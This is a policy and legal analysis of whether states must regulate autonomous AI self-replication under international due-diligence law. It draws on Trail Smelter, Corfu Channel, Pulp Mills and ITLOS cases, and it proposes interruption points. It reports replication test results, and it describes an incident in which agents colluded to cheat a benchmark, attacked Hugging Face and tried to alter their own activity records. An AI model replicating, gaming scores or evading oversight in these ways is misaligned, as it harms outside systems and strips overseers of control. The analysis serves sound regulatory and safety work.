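# What regulation would satisfy a state's duty to prevent autonomous AI replication

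## Autonomous AI replication and the duty to prevent cross-border harm

An AI system replicates autonomously when it obtains computers, copies itself onto them and keeps the copies running without human authorisation. AI risk researchers worry about this because switching off the original would not stop the copies. The copies could also spread outside the developer's country, so preventing them is partly a matter of international law, which has long required states to take reasonable care that activities under their control do not seriously harm other states. That duty grew out of disputes over smelter smoke, naval mines and river pollution. Lawyers disagree about whether it extends to software that spreads by itself.

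### What autonomous replication is

An AI model's core is its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run a copy with the same capabilities as the original. Normally a person does the copying, but in autonomous replication the system itself obtains its weights, finds machines (by renting them or breaking into them), installs the copy and keeps it running, for instance by paying the hosting bill or moving elsewhere when someone tries to delete it. How much of this current systems can do is an empirical question, and the answer keeps changing.

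A computer worm also spreads from machine to machine without permission, but its author fixes its method in advance. The method usually exploits a particular flaw in a particular program, and once owners repair the flaw, the worm can't reach new machines that way. An AI system capable of replication could look for another way in, or rent a server under a false name instead of breaking in. A worm can also fit into a few kilobytes and run on ordinary machines, whereas the weights of a frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time) can fill hundreds of gigabytes or more and need costly specialised processors. Copies of such a model would therefore tend to be in data centres, whose owners a government can find.

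Theft of model weights by people is a separate problem that overlaps with autonomous replication. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of model weights out of the developer's systems, and a spy, an employee or the model itself may do it. A human thief still has to decide to run the stolen model, and police can look for the thief, but there may be nobody to arrest if the model copied itself. A stolen model might also replicate later, and a model with published weights could replicate without any exfiltration.

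Recalling a model that has replicated is hard because each copy is complete and can make more, so a clean-up that misses one may have to start again. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, describe a superintelligent system that spreads duplicates across the internet until "there is no central switch to flip", and they compare it to a virus. A less capable system would pose the same difficulty if, for example, it left its developer's systems in one country, rented servers in two others and damaged a hospital network in a fourth. Police may seize machines only in their own country and must ask for help abroad. The response depends on whether the other state has an applicable law, an office that handles such requests and the will to act quickly. These requests can take months, which leaves time for further replication because copying a file takes hours at most.

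### The duty to prevent harm to other states

Most of the law on this duty comes from three decisions. The *Trail Smelter Arbitration* (1941) concerned sulphur dioxide that drifted from a company's smelter in British Columbia into Washington State. The tribunal held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Canada had not questioned the general principle, and the tribunal held it responsible for the smelter's conduct.

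The Corfu Channel case arose in October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and 45 officers and sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because it must have known of them and gave no warning. The ICJ's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) established that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate other states' rights.

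In Pulp Mills, Argentina complained of two mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The ICJ (2010) found that Uruguay had breached a treaty by granting the permits without first informing the joint river commission and notifying Argentina. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that the court found no breach of the duty to prevent pollution. The court also said that due diligence, the standard of care in such cases, involves appropriate rules, "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", and administrative control over public and private operators.

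Due diligence makes this an obligation of conduct, which requires a state to make the necessary effort but not to achieve a particular result. Argentina argued before the ICJ for a duty of result, under which pollution alone would have proved a breach, and the court rejected that reading. The *Trail Smelter Arbitration* had already cited a Swiss dispute in which one canton wanted its neighbour's shooting range to pose no danger at all, and the federal court held that this went too far. Likewise, a government that had done everything reasonable to prevent an AI system from escaping the country would not have broken the duty if one escaped anyway. What counts as reasonable depends partly on a state's capabilities, which the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), on climate change, treats as a key factor in setting the standard.

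The duty applies to private companies indirectly. A company's acts are not ordinarily the state's acts, but the state is responsible for its own omissions, such as failing to make or enforce a rule. The 1941 award was worded more loosely and held Canada responsible for "the conduct of the Trail Smelter" itself. In 2010 the ICJ said more precisely that a state is responsible if it failed to take all appropriate measures to enforce its rules on an operator under its jurisdiction. If the duty did not cover companies in this way, it would matter little for AI, because companies develop most frontier models. A state can also be responsible when no human culprit has been identified. Albania was held responsible for failing to warn about mines even though nobody could identify who had laid them.

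These precedents apply differently to the countries in the hospital example. The state where the developer works is in roughly the same position as Canada and Uruguay were, because it can find and regulate the operator. The states where the copies run are closer to Albania, because something dangerous is on their territory that they did not put there, and their responsibility depends largely on what they knew. According to the ICJ's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, a summary of the judgment, the mere presence of the mines did not make Albania responsible. The Court inferred Albania's knowledge from the circumstances. The minelayers must have spent at least two hours near a coast that Albania was watching closely, and naval experts who visited the site concluded that a normal look-out would have noticed them. Few governments watch their data centres that closely, so a host state could honestly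 plead ignorance unless the law also obliges it to look.

The injured state also may not simply remove the danger itself. Three weeks after the explosions, the British Navy swept the Corfu Channel without Albania's consent and cut 22 mines. The ICJ held unanimously that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, even though Albania had completely failed in its own duties. The analogy is imperfect because deleting a program from a foreign server involves no warships. Still, a state that cannot count on a right to delete the copies itself depends heavily on the diligence of the states where they are.

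### Whether the duty covers AI

All three cases concerned physical things crossing or lying in physical territory. Druzin and colleagues nonetheless conclude that states must already regulate AI. They start from the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration states as follows: where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They trace the principle from environmental treaties into public health and trade law, and infer that it has become a general principle of international law. They then combine it with the right to life. Human rights law requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats as well as to refrain from killing, and courts and treaty bodies have applied this duty to dangerous industrial sites, natural disasters and harm abroad that originates in a state's own territory. For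 dangerous activities, the European Court of Human Rights has asked for rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision. A state can breach the obligation before anyone dies, which is important if the harm cannot be undone.

Much of this depends on how far the precautionary principle reaches, and authorities disagree about that. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that a World Trade Organization panel in 2006 knew of no authoritative decision recognising precaution as general international law, and that one scholar, Arie Trouwborst, confines it to the environment. They also report a reading in which the principle protects states that choose to regulate early from complaints under trade law, but does not require any state to do so. Their argument is also limited because it concerns human extinction, and the right to life covers lesser disasters only where lives are at stake. It would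 largely not apply to a replicating system that emptied bank accounts in a neighbouring country.

Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, rely less on new law. They regard due diligence as a standard of behaviour within a patchwork of existing obligations that apply to any technology. Two of these obligations are general. The Corfu Channel rule binds a state that knew or should have known of an act on its territory contrary to another state's rights. Coco and Dias think a government should know that an AI system may fail in situations for which its developer did not train it, because such failures are well documented. The no-harm principle, which dates from Trail Smelter, requires significant harm, but the harm may come from a lawful activity, and the duty of care begins when the risk arises. Here they draw on the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international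 law. Its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, a description that fits autonomous replication rather well. The Commission also expects states to keep up with scientific developments.

Yet those articles apply only to physical uses of territory with physical effects across the border. Coco and Dias answer that the principle is wider than the articles. Its early history includes disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, and the Commission's own rapporteur wrote in 1983 that nobody had meant to restrict the topic to ecology. They also point to practice on non-physical losses, including lost revenue and anxiety over nuclear damage. This shows that the principle can extend beyond physical harm, but not that states have accepted it for software. A copy that disabled a power grid might satisfy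 even the articles' narrow wording, but one that stole data probably would not. A second drawback, which Coco and Dias accept, is that a state breaches the Corfu Channel rule only once the harmful act occurs, and the no-harm principle only once harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate for it. Other governments could urge a careless state to act sooner, but under these two rules they could not claim a breach before the copies escaped.

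Lawyers who work on cyber operations have been more reluctant. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding restatement of the law on cyber operations by an international group of experts, recognises due diligence but interprets it narrowly. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026), by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and published by the Lieber Institute, quotes a 2021 law review article on the experts' position. According to that article, they found a more limited duty than in environmental law, with a high threshold of harm, an absolute requirement of knowledge and no "duty to prevent or even monitor". Applied to replication, this duty would require host states to act once they knew that copies on their territory were causing serious harm. It would not require them to search for copies, or require the developer's home state to regulate beforehand.

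Jensen warned in July 2026 against enlarging that duty by borrowing from the climate opinion, where the ICJ called for "a heightened degree of vigilance and prevention" and endorsed action on plausible indications of risk. He does not discuss AI. He worries that governments would have to monitor the networks on their territory, which brings dangers to human rights, and supervise private firms that many governments have deliberately left alone. States with little technical capacity might breach a standard they could not meet. Notification rules would also cover the espionage and sabotage that states now carry out against one another. Due diligence varies by sector, he argues, and the judges confined their opinion to the environment.

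These are good reasons not to make every government inspect all internet traffic, but they are weaker objections to regulating the companies that train frontier models. Such a company is more like a pulp mill than an anonymous hacker, because it is an identifiable operator carrying out a planned activity in a place the state controls. A government can examine its precautions without reading anybody's messages. Waiting until the state knows about an operation makes some sense if the state can still stop it then, but a state may learn of replication only after the copies have left its territory. Governments can also hardly claim that they had no warning. Druzin and colleagues quote the British deputy prime minister, who told the UN General Assembly in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

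The sceptic's best reply is that customary law comes from what states do and accept as binding, so arguing that a rule would be sensible does not establish it. On climate change, the ICJ could draw on a body of treaties and an established scientific account. AI has much less of both, and Druzin and colleagues concede that scientists have reached no consensus on the existential threat. There is little state practice in cyberspace, and it supports both sides. Coco and Dias record that Finland, France and the Netherlands have each described due diligence as an obligation as well as a principle, while Jensen sees no consensus on how it applies.

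The two camps disagree less than it first appears, since both accept that a state has some duty when it knows its territory is the source of serious harm to another state. The case for a broader duty of prevention is stronger for a state where a frontier developer works, because that state has an operator to regulate and notice of the risk, than for a state that would have to search its data centres for copies. The duty also has a stronger legal basis in the due diligence rules than in precaution as a general principle. No court has settled the matter for AI, and the remaining sections cover what would satisfy the duty if it binds.

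## How replication proceeds and where a state can interrupt it

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, divides replication into four stages: obtaining money and computers, getting the model's weights, installing a copy, and keeping it running. Different companies control what an AI system needs at each stage. A government can try to interrupt any stage by imposing a duty on the company best able to intervene.

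The stages come from *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the AI Security Institute released in 2025. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues wrote its 86 tasks in 20 families and gave them to five frontier models, with simulated versions of outside services such as cloud providers. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of them in their hardest versions. The team concluded that the models posed no credible threat yet but were improving rapidly.

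Later scores support the second half of that judgment. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tasks are still separate and simplified. The institute argues that a model that fails them probably can't replicate, but it does not claim that a model that passes them can.

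### Obtaining money and computers

An AI system can rent computers or take over somebody else's. Renting requires an account, a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity. In 2025, models could already navigate cloud providers' websites, choose suitable machines and handle cryptocurrency, and they had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check, which required a fake identity document and a matching selfie. The institute expected better image generators to improve those results substantially, so a government should not assume that models still fail the check.

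Cloud providers and payment firms can interrupt this stage, and the natural measure is know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a provider to verify its customers' identities and watch for suspicious use. Banks in most countries already have such duties under anti-money-laundering law, and a legislature could extend them to companies that rent out computing power. The rules would be less effective against a model with a human accomplice who opens the account.

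KYC rules also do nothing about hijacked computers, because hijacking one doesn't involve signing up as a customer. A computer's security depends on its owner and, for household electronics, largely on the manufacturer, who decides whether a product has a proper login and receives updates. Product-security law is the relevant measure here, though most people would not think of it as AI regulation.

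### Getting hold of the weights

Only the developer can guard unpublished weights. In one family of RepliBench tasks, models had to get past security measures of varying strength to move a set of weights to another server, and they struggled against the more realistic defences. A state can require such defences through containment rules or as a condition of licensing.

Neither measure helps once the weights are public, since anyone can then download them, including another AI system. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in tests at the safety group Palisade Research, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Their agents had to copy a model from one machine to another, but in some runs they downloaded it from Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models, although nobody had suggested this. Publication also lets users cheaply remove the model's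 trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, as the institute warns in its *Trends Report*. The state's opportunity to intervene therefore comes before publication, when it can require the developer to test whether the model can replicate. If this duty applies only above a compute threshold, small models may escape it.

Some agents could replicate without copying any weights. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents built on frameworks such as OpenClaw, software that helps a language model pursue long tasks. A set of text files of about 50 kilobytes distinguishes one such agent from another, so an agent can replicate by copying those files while the underlying model stays where it is. Securing the weights would not prevent this. But if a company hosts the model, it can disable every copy it notices by closing the accounts those copies use.

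### Installing a copy and keeping it running

Models did worst at deploying themselves on new machines and keeping their access. In the third quarter of 2025, the institute's five top-scoring models were still much better at obtaining money and computers than at either of these stages. Models had trouble creating a copy that could then make another copy, and building a lasting deployment from scratch.

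A cloud provider can intervene at both stages because it owns the hardware, knows which customer is using it and can switch it off. The law could require providers to look for signs of an unauthorised model and to suspend machines when an authority orders it. Incident reporting supports this duty, since a provider will search more effectively if the developer has reported which model is missing.

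Network operators may be able to spot the copying itself. Specialists quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would be conspicuous. Operators can measure traffic volume without reading anyone's messages. But smaller models are harder to detect this way. A model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. One with 8 billion, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about four gigabytes, roughly the size of a film download. A rule that flagged every transfer of that size would overwhelm operators with false alarms.

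| Stage | Who can interrupt it | Kind of rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining money and computers | Cloud provider | KYC rules for renting computing power | Human accomplices; hijacked accounts |
| Obtaining money and computers | Payment firm | Customer identification; duty to freeze suspicious accounts | Cryptocurrency outside regulated firms |
| Obtaining money and computers | Device maker | Product-security law on logins and updates | Insecure devices already in homes |
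| Getting hold of the weights | Developer | Containment duties; licensing, with a replication test before publication | Weights that are already public |
| Installing a copy | Cloud provider | Duty to look for unauthorised models | Hard to tell from a customer's normal use |
| Installing a copy | Network operator | Duty to flag unusually large transfers | Small models |
| Keeping it running | Cloud provider | Duty to suspend machines on an authority's order; incident reporting | Providers in states that do not cooperate |
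| Keeping it running | Network operator | Duty to cut off infected devices | Copies scattered over many home networks |
| Keeping it running | Developer that hosts a model | Duty to close the accounts of replicating agents | Agents that run on published models |

### Tests of the whole process

RepliBench measured each skill separately, whereas Air and colleagues tested hacking and copying in one run. They instructed an agent to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests. The researchers made the task easy in important ways. The server had one simple flaw, no defences, and the specialised processors that the copy needed. The agent did not have to earn money, pass an identity check or hide.

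| Model | Weights | Successes in runs without a refusal | Success rate | Success rate counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
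| Qwen3.5-122B | Published | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Published | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Published | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Published | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that it was good at breaking into a weak server and setting up a model there. The Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers and had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them those of Qwen3.5-122B to copy. The result therefore doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 could have escaped from its developer, Anthropic. The Qwen models did copy themselves, so the most relevant result for a regulator may be the 33% for Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download and which ran on a single data-centre processor.

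The success rate rose from 6% with Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Most failures came after the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 64% of its runs but produced a working copy in only 19%, which fits the institute's finding that installation is harder than obtaining computers.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. It copied itself to the second machine, that copy attacked the third, and the next copy attacked the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

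Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company network with even moderate monitoring. His point is fair, and encouraging for regulators, because it implies that ordinary security would stop many attempts. A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before somebody deletes it. In separate laboratory runs, third-generation attempts by Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 6% of the time. At that rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts, on equally weak servers, to replace itself once. If better security halved the success rate and faster shutdowns halved the number of attempts, each copy would leave a quarter as many successors. Several imperfect measures can therefore stop the growth together even if each would fail alone.

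### Small models on household devices

The discussion so far has assumed that copies need data centres, where a government can find an owner to regulate. But in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, written for Anthropic in October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) warned that small models may be months away from copying themselves across internet-connected household devices.

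The first experiment showed only that cheap hardware can run a capable model. It split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and the model produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) a second. In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes the main experiment, which tested whether an AI worm could spread. The researchers configured eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices, put the worm on one and gave it the task of reaching the rest. GLM-5.2, a large model with published weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports that it reached seven in the fifth, and that it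 installed a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rather than a copy of itself. Small models could carry out many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. When they left notes for their successors, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

Gregory Kurtzer, a software executive whom Nolan quotes, objected that the worm had been instructed to spread and that the target machines required no login. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Zhou and Freeman concede much of this. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports them saying that the results are an upper bound and that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They forecast that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, those models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by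 the end of 2026, and small replicators may become possible soon afterwards.

Even a modest version of this threat would bypass most of the intervention points in the first table. The copies would need no cloud account, payment or stolen weights, so device makers and network operators would be the main companies a state could regulate. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days. At three days per doubling, one infected device would become a million in about two months. That would give an authority time to respond if somebody noticed early, but a request for foreign assistance could easily take longer than two months.

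### The break-in at Hugging Face

In all these experiments, researchers told the models to replicate. By late 2025, the institute had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. An incident in July 2026 showed that agents may nonetheless attack outsiders without being told to.

OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, each in an environment meant to isolate it from the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what investigators from the evaluation group METR and the safety group Redwood Research found. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, obtaining data and trying to gain deeper access. Their most common reason was to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked so that they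 could manipulate it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

This was a serious loss of control, but apparently not replication, since Greenblatt describes no agent that installed its own weights outside OpenAI. OpenAI had started the agents and could stop them by ending their runs once it understood what they were doing. The agents were trying to get a better score, and surviving copies would not obviously have helped them do so. The investigation did not cover the extent of the security compromise, so some caution is necessary.

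The incident is still relevant to two of the four stages. The agents found credentials and used them to reach another organisation's computers, which is part of obtaining resources. They also tried to alter records of their own activity, a skill that would help copies to keep running, although the investigators did not see them succeed in changing the original transcripts. For a regulator, the most troubling fact may be that OpenAI did not know the agents were misbehaving. A duty to shut down a misbehaving system achieves little unless developers must also monitor it closely enough to detect the misbehaviour. OpenAI has since tightened its safeguards.

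### What a state can now be taken to know

Under the Corfu Channel rule, it matters what a state should have known, and that depends on the evidence available at the time. In early 2025 a government could reasonably have treated replication as a problem for later, because the best available tests had found no credible threat. By the end of 2026 that position is very hard to defend.

Any government with a frontier developer on its territory can be taken to know that published models have, in tests, broken into weak servers and copied themselves across borders, and that success rates have risen steeply within a year. It can also be taken to know that agents sometimes attack outsiders without instructions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, besides the Hugging Face case, METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent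 misbehaviour across the major AI companies. A government also cannot assume that developers will hold back a model because it can replicate. Air and colleagues point out that Anthropic has removed this ability from the capability thresholds that trigger its stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI's framework no longer makes release depend on it. Britain would find it especially hard to plead ignorance, because its own institute ran many of the tests.

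No experiment has yet shown a model replicating against competent defenders, or copies surviving for months while people try to remove them. This uncertainty affects how strict the developer's home state should be more than whether it needs to take any measures.

A state where copies might arrive can foresee that its data centres might someday host a replicating model, but that is not the same as knowing that a particular copy is running on a particular machine. Present evidence supports expecting such a state to have an office that can receive a warning and the legal power to act on it.

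Household devices are an exception because their weakness was well known before anyone tested an AI system on them. 华尔街见闻 notes that Kimwolf, a conventional network of hijacked devices, infected more than two million at its peak, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. Even a government that doubts Anthropic's forecast can require manufacturers to secure these products, simply because strangers can take them over in large numbers.

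## How courts judge whether a state's measures were enough

If a model copied itself out of one country and damaged a hospital network in another, a court would examine what the first government knew about the risk and what it had done about it. No court has yet judged a country's AI rules in this way, but international judges have decided how much care is enough in seabed mining, fishing, river pollution and climate change. Their answers overlap enough to provide six questions for assessing an AI law.

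### What a state must put in place

The fullest answer comes from *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that mines the seabed beyond national waters needs a state to sponsor it, and the sponsor must "ensure" that the company follows the rules. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, had sponsored such a company and feared that an accident could cost more than the country could pay. Nauru prompted the International Seabed Authority, which regulates this mining, to ask the Chamber what measures a sponsor must take. AI raises nearly the same problem, because a private company does something risky and other countries want to know what its government owes them.

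The Chamber read "ensure" as a duty to make the best possible efforts, which is an obligation of conduct like the one in Pulp Mills. A sponsoring state that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable if the company it sponsors still causes damage.

Those measures must include laws, regulations and administrative measures, so a statute that no official applies falls short. A contract with the company can't replace them, which matters for voluntary commitments. They must also be "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance, which the Chamber explained as agreeable to reason and not arbitrary. It declined to list specific measures, because policy choices belong to governments and legal systems differ. But a government must consider the relevant options objectively and in good faith. It could defend choosing strict inspections over licensing for AI developers, but would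 struggle to defend a rule with an exemption for one favoured company.

The opinion also requires the sponsor's laws to be in force for as long as the mining contract runs and to cover duties that continue after exploration ends. The state must keep these laws under review, since advances in science and technology may make once-adequate measures inadequate. For AI, the equivalent period extends beyond the training run, because a model's weights can be copied for as long as anyone stores them. A security rule that lapsed when the developer retired the model would leave a capable system unguarded.

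More dangerous activities demand more care. The Chamber ranked prospecting for minerals below exploration, and exploration below commercial extraction. In a similar ranking for AI, training a small model for one narrow task might come lowest, testing a frontier model on an isolated network higher, and giving that model's agents access to the internet or publishing its weights highest. A law that imposed the same light duties on all of these activities would probably be adequate only for the safest.

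### Why good rules are not enough

Paragraph 197 of the Pulp Mills judgment requires vigilance in enforcement, such as monitoring operators. Other judges soon applied this standard beyond rivers. The Seabed Disputes Chamber adopted it a year later, and the full tribunal then applied it in ITLOS (2015) to states whose flagged vessels fish illegally in another country's waters. The judges conceded that a fishing vessel's relationship to its flag state is not quite like a mining company's relationship to its sponsoring state, but held that the Chamber's account of due diligence applied in full.

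They also defined the enforcement duty more precisely. A flag state chooses its own laws, but those laws must include a way to monitor compliance, and the penalties must both deter offenders and take away what they gained. Taking away the gains matters for AI because a developer could earn a great deal by releasing a model before completing the required tests. If the early release brought in an extra $100 million and the maximum fine was $1 million, the company could treat the fine as a business expense.

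When a coastal state reports illegal fishing, the flag state must also investigate, take any action needed and tell the coastal state what it did. By the same reasoning, if a cloud provider in one country found copies of a model on its machines and traced them to a developer in another, the developer's government could not ignore a report about them.

The tribunal held that a flag state breaches its duty by failing to take the necessary measures, so the frequency of illegal fishing is irrelevant to whether a breach occurred. A government that had done nothing to prevent AI replication could therefore be in breach after a single model escaped. A government might still have a good defence after several escapes if its system was sound, though in practice repeated escapes would make a judge doubt that it was.

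Proving a lack of diligence can be difficult. Argentina failed to do so in Pulp Mills, where the ICJ found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had been insufficiently diligent about pollution from the mill (quoted in Cariboni, 2010, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*). Argentina could at least sample the river, which it shared with Uruguay. A country harmed by a replicating model would need inspection reports and security plans held by a foreign government and a private company, both of which would have reasons to keep them secret.

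### What the climate opinion adds

The ICJ addressed due diligence again in its 2025 climate opinion. The judges required states to have a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and means of enforcement, and to be vigilant enough to make it work. The system must regulate both public and private operators. Pulp Mills and the seabed and fishing opinions interpreted treaties, but in the climate opinion the court derived the requirement from customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

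How strict the standard is depends on how probable and how serious the harm is. The ICJ gave no formula for combining the two, and for replication both are uncertain. The probability of a lasting escape is hard to estimate because every test so far has used weak defences. The severity depends on what the copies do. A model that mined cryptocurrency on stolen machines would be a costly nuisance, whereas one that attacked hospitals could kill people. The court requires states to seek the scientific information they need to assess the risk. Lack of capacity may excuse a state from this duty, but a state that can afford to test models, or can order developers to do so, could not use its ignorance as an excuse.

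The court also expects states to use readily available technology against a risk, taking into account its cost and what the state can afford. On a developer's network, this would plausibly include logging what agents do and limiting what they can send out. States should be cautious with technology that creates risks of its own. For example, a program that found copies of an AI on other people's servers and deleted them might destroy the owners' data, and it would often operate on foreign territory.

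The climate opinion also offers a way around the dispute over whether precaution is a general principle of international law. The Seabed Disputes Chamber had treated precaution as part of due diligence, and the ICJ agreed. On this view, a state that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" has not been diligent. So if the duty of due diligence covers AI, a complaining state may not need to show that precaution binds states as a separate principle. The published tests of AI replication surely count as plausible indications of risk.

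The state must also ensure that someone assesses the risk before the activity begins. In Pulp Mills, the ICJ held that a state had not been diligent if it allowed an industrial project to proceed without an environmental impact assessment when the project might cause serious cross-border harm. The climate opinion treats this as one case of a wider duty to assess environmental risks. Each state decides what an assessment must contain, and general procedures may cover many activities. That would suit AI, because a government could set one replication test for all frontier models instead of designing a new one each time.

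The assessment has to happen earlier than public release, however. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so an assessment due only at release would have come too late. The natural deadline is when a model first gets tools and a network connection that it could use to reach outside computers.

These opinions also bear on when a state breaks its duty. Coco and Dias accept that under the no-harm principle other governments could not claim a breach until harm had occurred. The ICJ, however, applied the duty of prevention to risks of significant harm before any harm has occurred. The Seabed Disputes Chamber likewise described a sponsoring state's failure as wrongful even if no damage followed, though it left the consequences to customary law. If judges took the same view of AI, a neighbouring state could complain about the lack of a law before any model escaped.

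### Six questions for an AI measure

The questions below summarize what the judges required and adapt it to AI. Together they make up the test of appropriate measures, though no court has set out that test as a checklist.

| Question | Who required it | A clear failure for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rule binding? | ITLOS, on seabed mining | Developers can ignore the rule without breaking any law |
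| Does it cover all relevant operators? | ICJ, on river pollution and climate change | The law exempts a state laboratory that trains frontier models |
| Is risk assessed beforehand? | ICJ, on river pollution and climate change | Nobody tests for replication before agents can reach the internet |
| Is conduct monitored? | ICJ, on river pollution; ITLOS, on fishing | No official ever inspects a developer |
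| Is breach punished? | ITLOS, on fishing | Breaking the rule is more profitable than obeying it, even after the fine |
| Is the rule kept up to date? | ITLOS, on seabed mining | The rule relies on an identity check that models have learned to pass |

Identifying the relevant operators is harder for AI than for a mill, because several kinds of company can interrupt replication. An operator is relevant if its activity creates a substantial part of the risk or if it controls something that a replicating model needs. Frontier developers clearly qualify, and so do large cloud providers. A compute threshold may exempt developers of smaller models, which is defensible only while those models can't replicate. Such an exemption can quickly become outdated, as Qwen3.6-27B showed by copying itself in a third of the test runs it didn't refuse.

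A single measure doesn't have to satisfy all six questions. A duty to report incidents, for example, helps an authority monitor developers but doesn't require any assessment in advance. A court would look at the whole system and ask whether other rules fill the gap. But strength in one area can't always make up for weakness in another. Pulp Mills requires a state both to adopt rules and to enforce them vigilantly, so even a very strict statute is not enough without inspectors.

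The greater the risk, the more a court would expect of a state's measures. One inspection a year might be enough for a company that trains modest models on an isolated network, but hardly for one that runs thousands of frontier agents at once. What a court expects would also depend on the state's capacity and current international standards.

### A good law that nobody enforces

A hypothetical country has two frontier developers. Its parliament passes an AI act that requires both to test each model's ability to replicate itself before connecting it to the internet, to secure the weights, and to report any escape within a day. Fines can reach a tenth of a company's annual revenue. The act gives a ministry the power to inspect, but the ministry hires no inspectors and never asks to see a test result. Three years later, a model at one of the companies finds a password in a shared folder, copies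 its weights to rented servers abroad and shuts down a port in a neighbouring country. It then emerges that the company had stopped running the replication test after the first year.

This is a fairly plain breach under Pulp Mills, because nobody monitored the companies. The act is binding, applies to both developers, requires an assessment beforehand and sets fines large enough to deter if enforced. But the assessment lapsed because no official checked for it, and the fines deterred nobody because a company that expects no inspection has little reason to fear a penalty. The ministry also could not keep the act up to date, because it knew nothing about how the rules were working.

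The Seabed Disputes Chamber requires a state's choice of measures to be reasonable, so the government could not defend its trust in the companies' own reports merely by arguing that international law leaves the choice to each state. A state may rely partly on self-reporting, but relying on it entirely for a high-risk activity, without one spot check in three years, is hard to call reasonable.

A better defence is that the country's failure did not cause the damage. Under the ITLOS opinion, a sponsoring state is liable only if its failure caused the damage, and a court may not presume that link. Here the link is easy to show, because a single request for the latest test results would have revealed that there were none. If the model had instead escaped through a software flaw nobody knew about, the neighbour could still argue that the country had been careless, but it might recover nothing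 for the port.

In a second version of this case, the ministry employs ten inspectors, who visit each company twice a year. They find the missing test, fine the company and order it to restrict the model's network access, but the company secretly removes the restriction a week before the escape. The country now has a strong case that it exercised due diligence, even though the port suffers the same damage.

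### Whether the test is too vague

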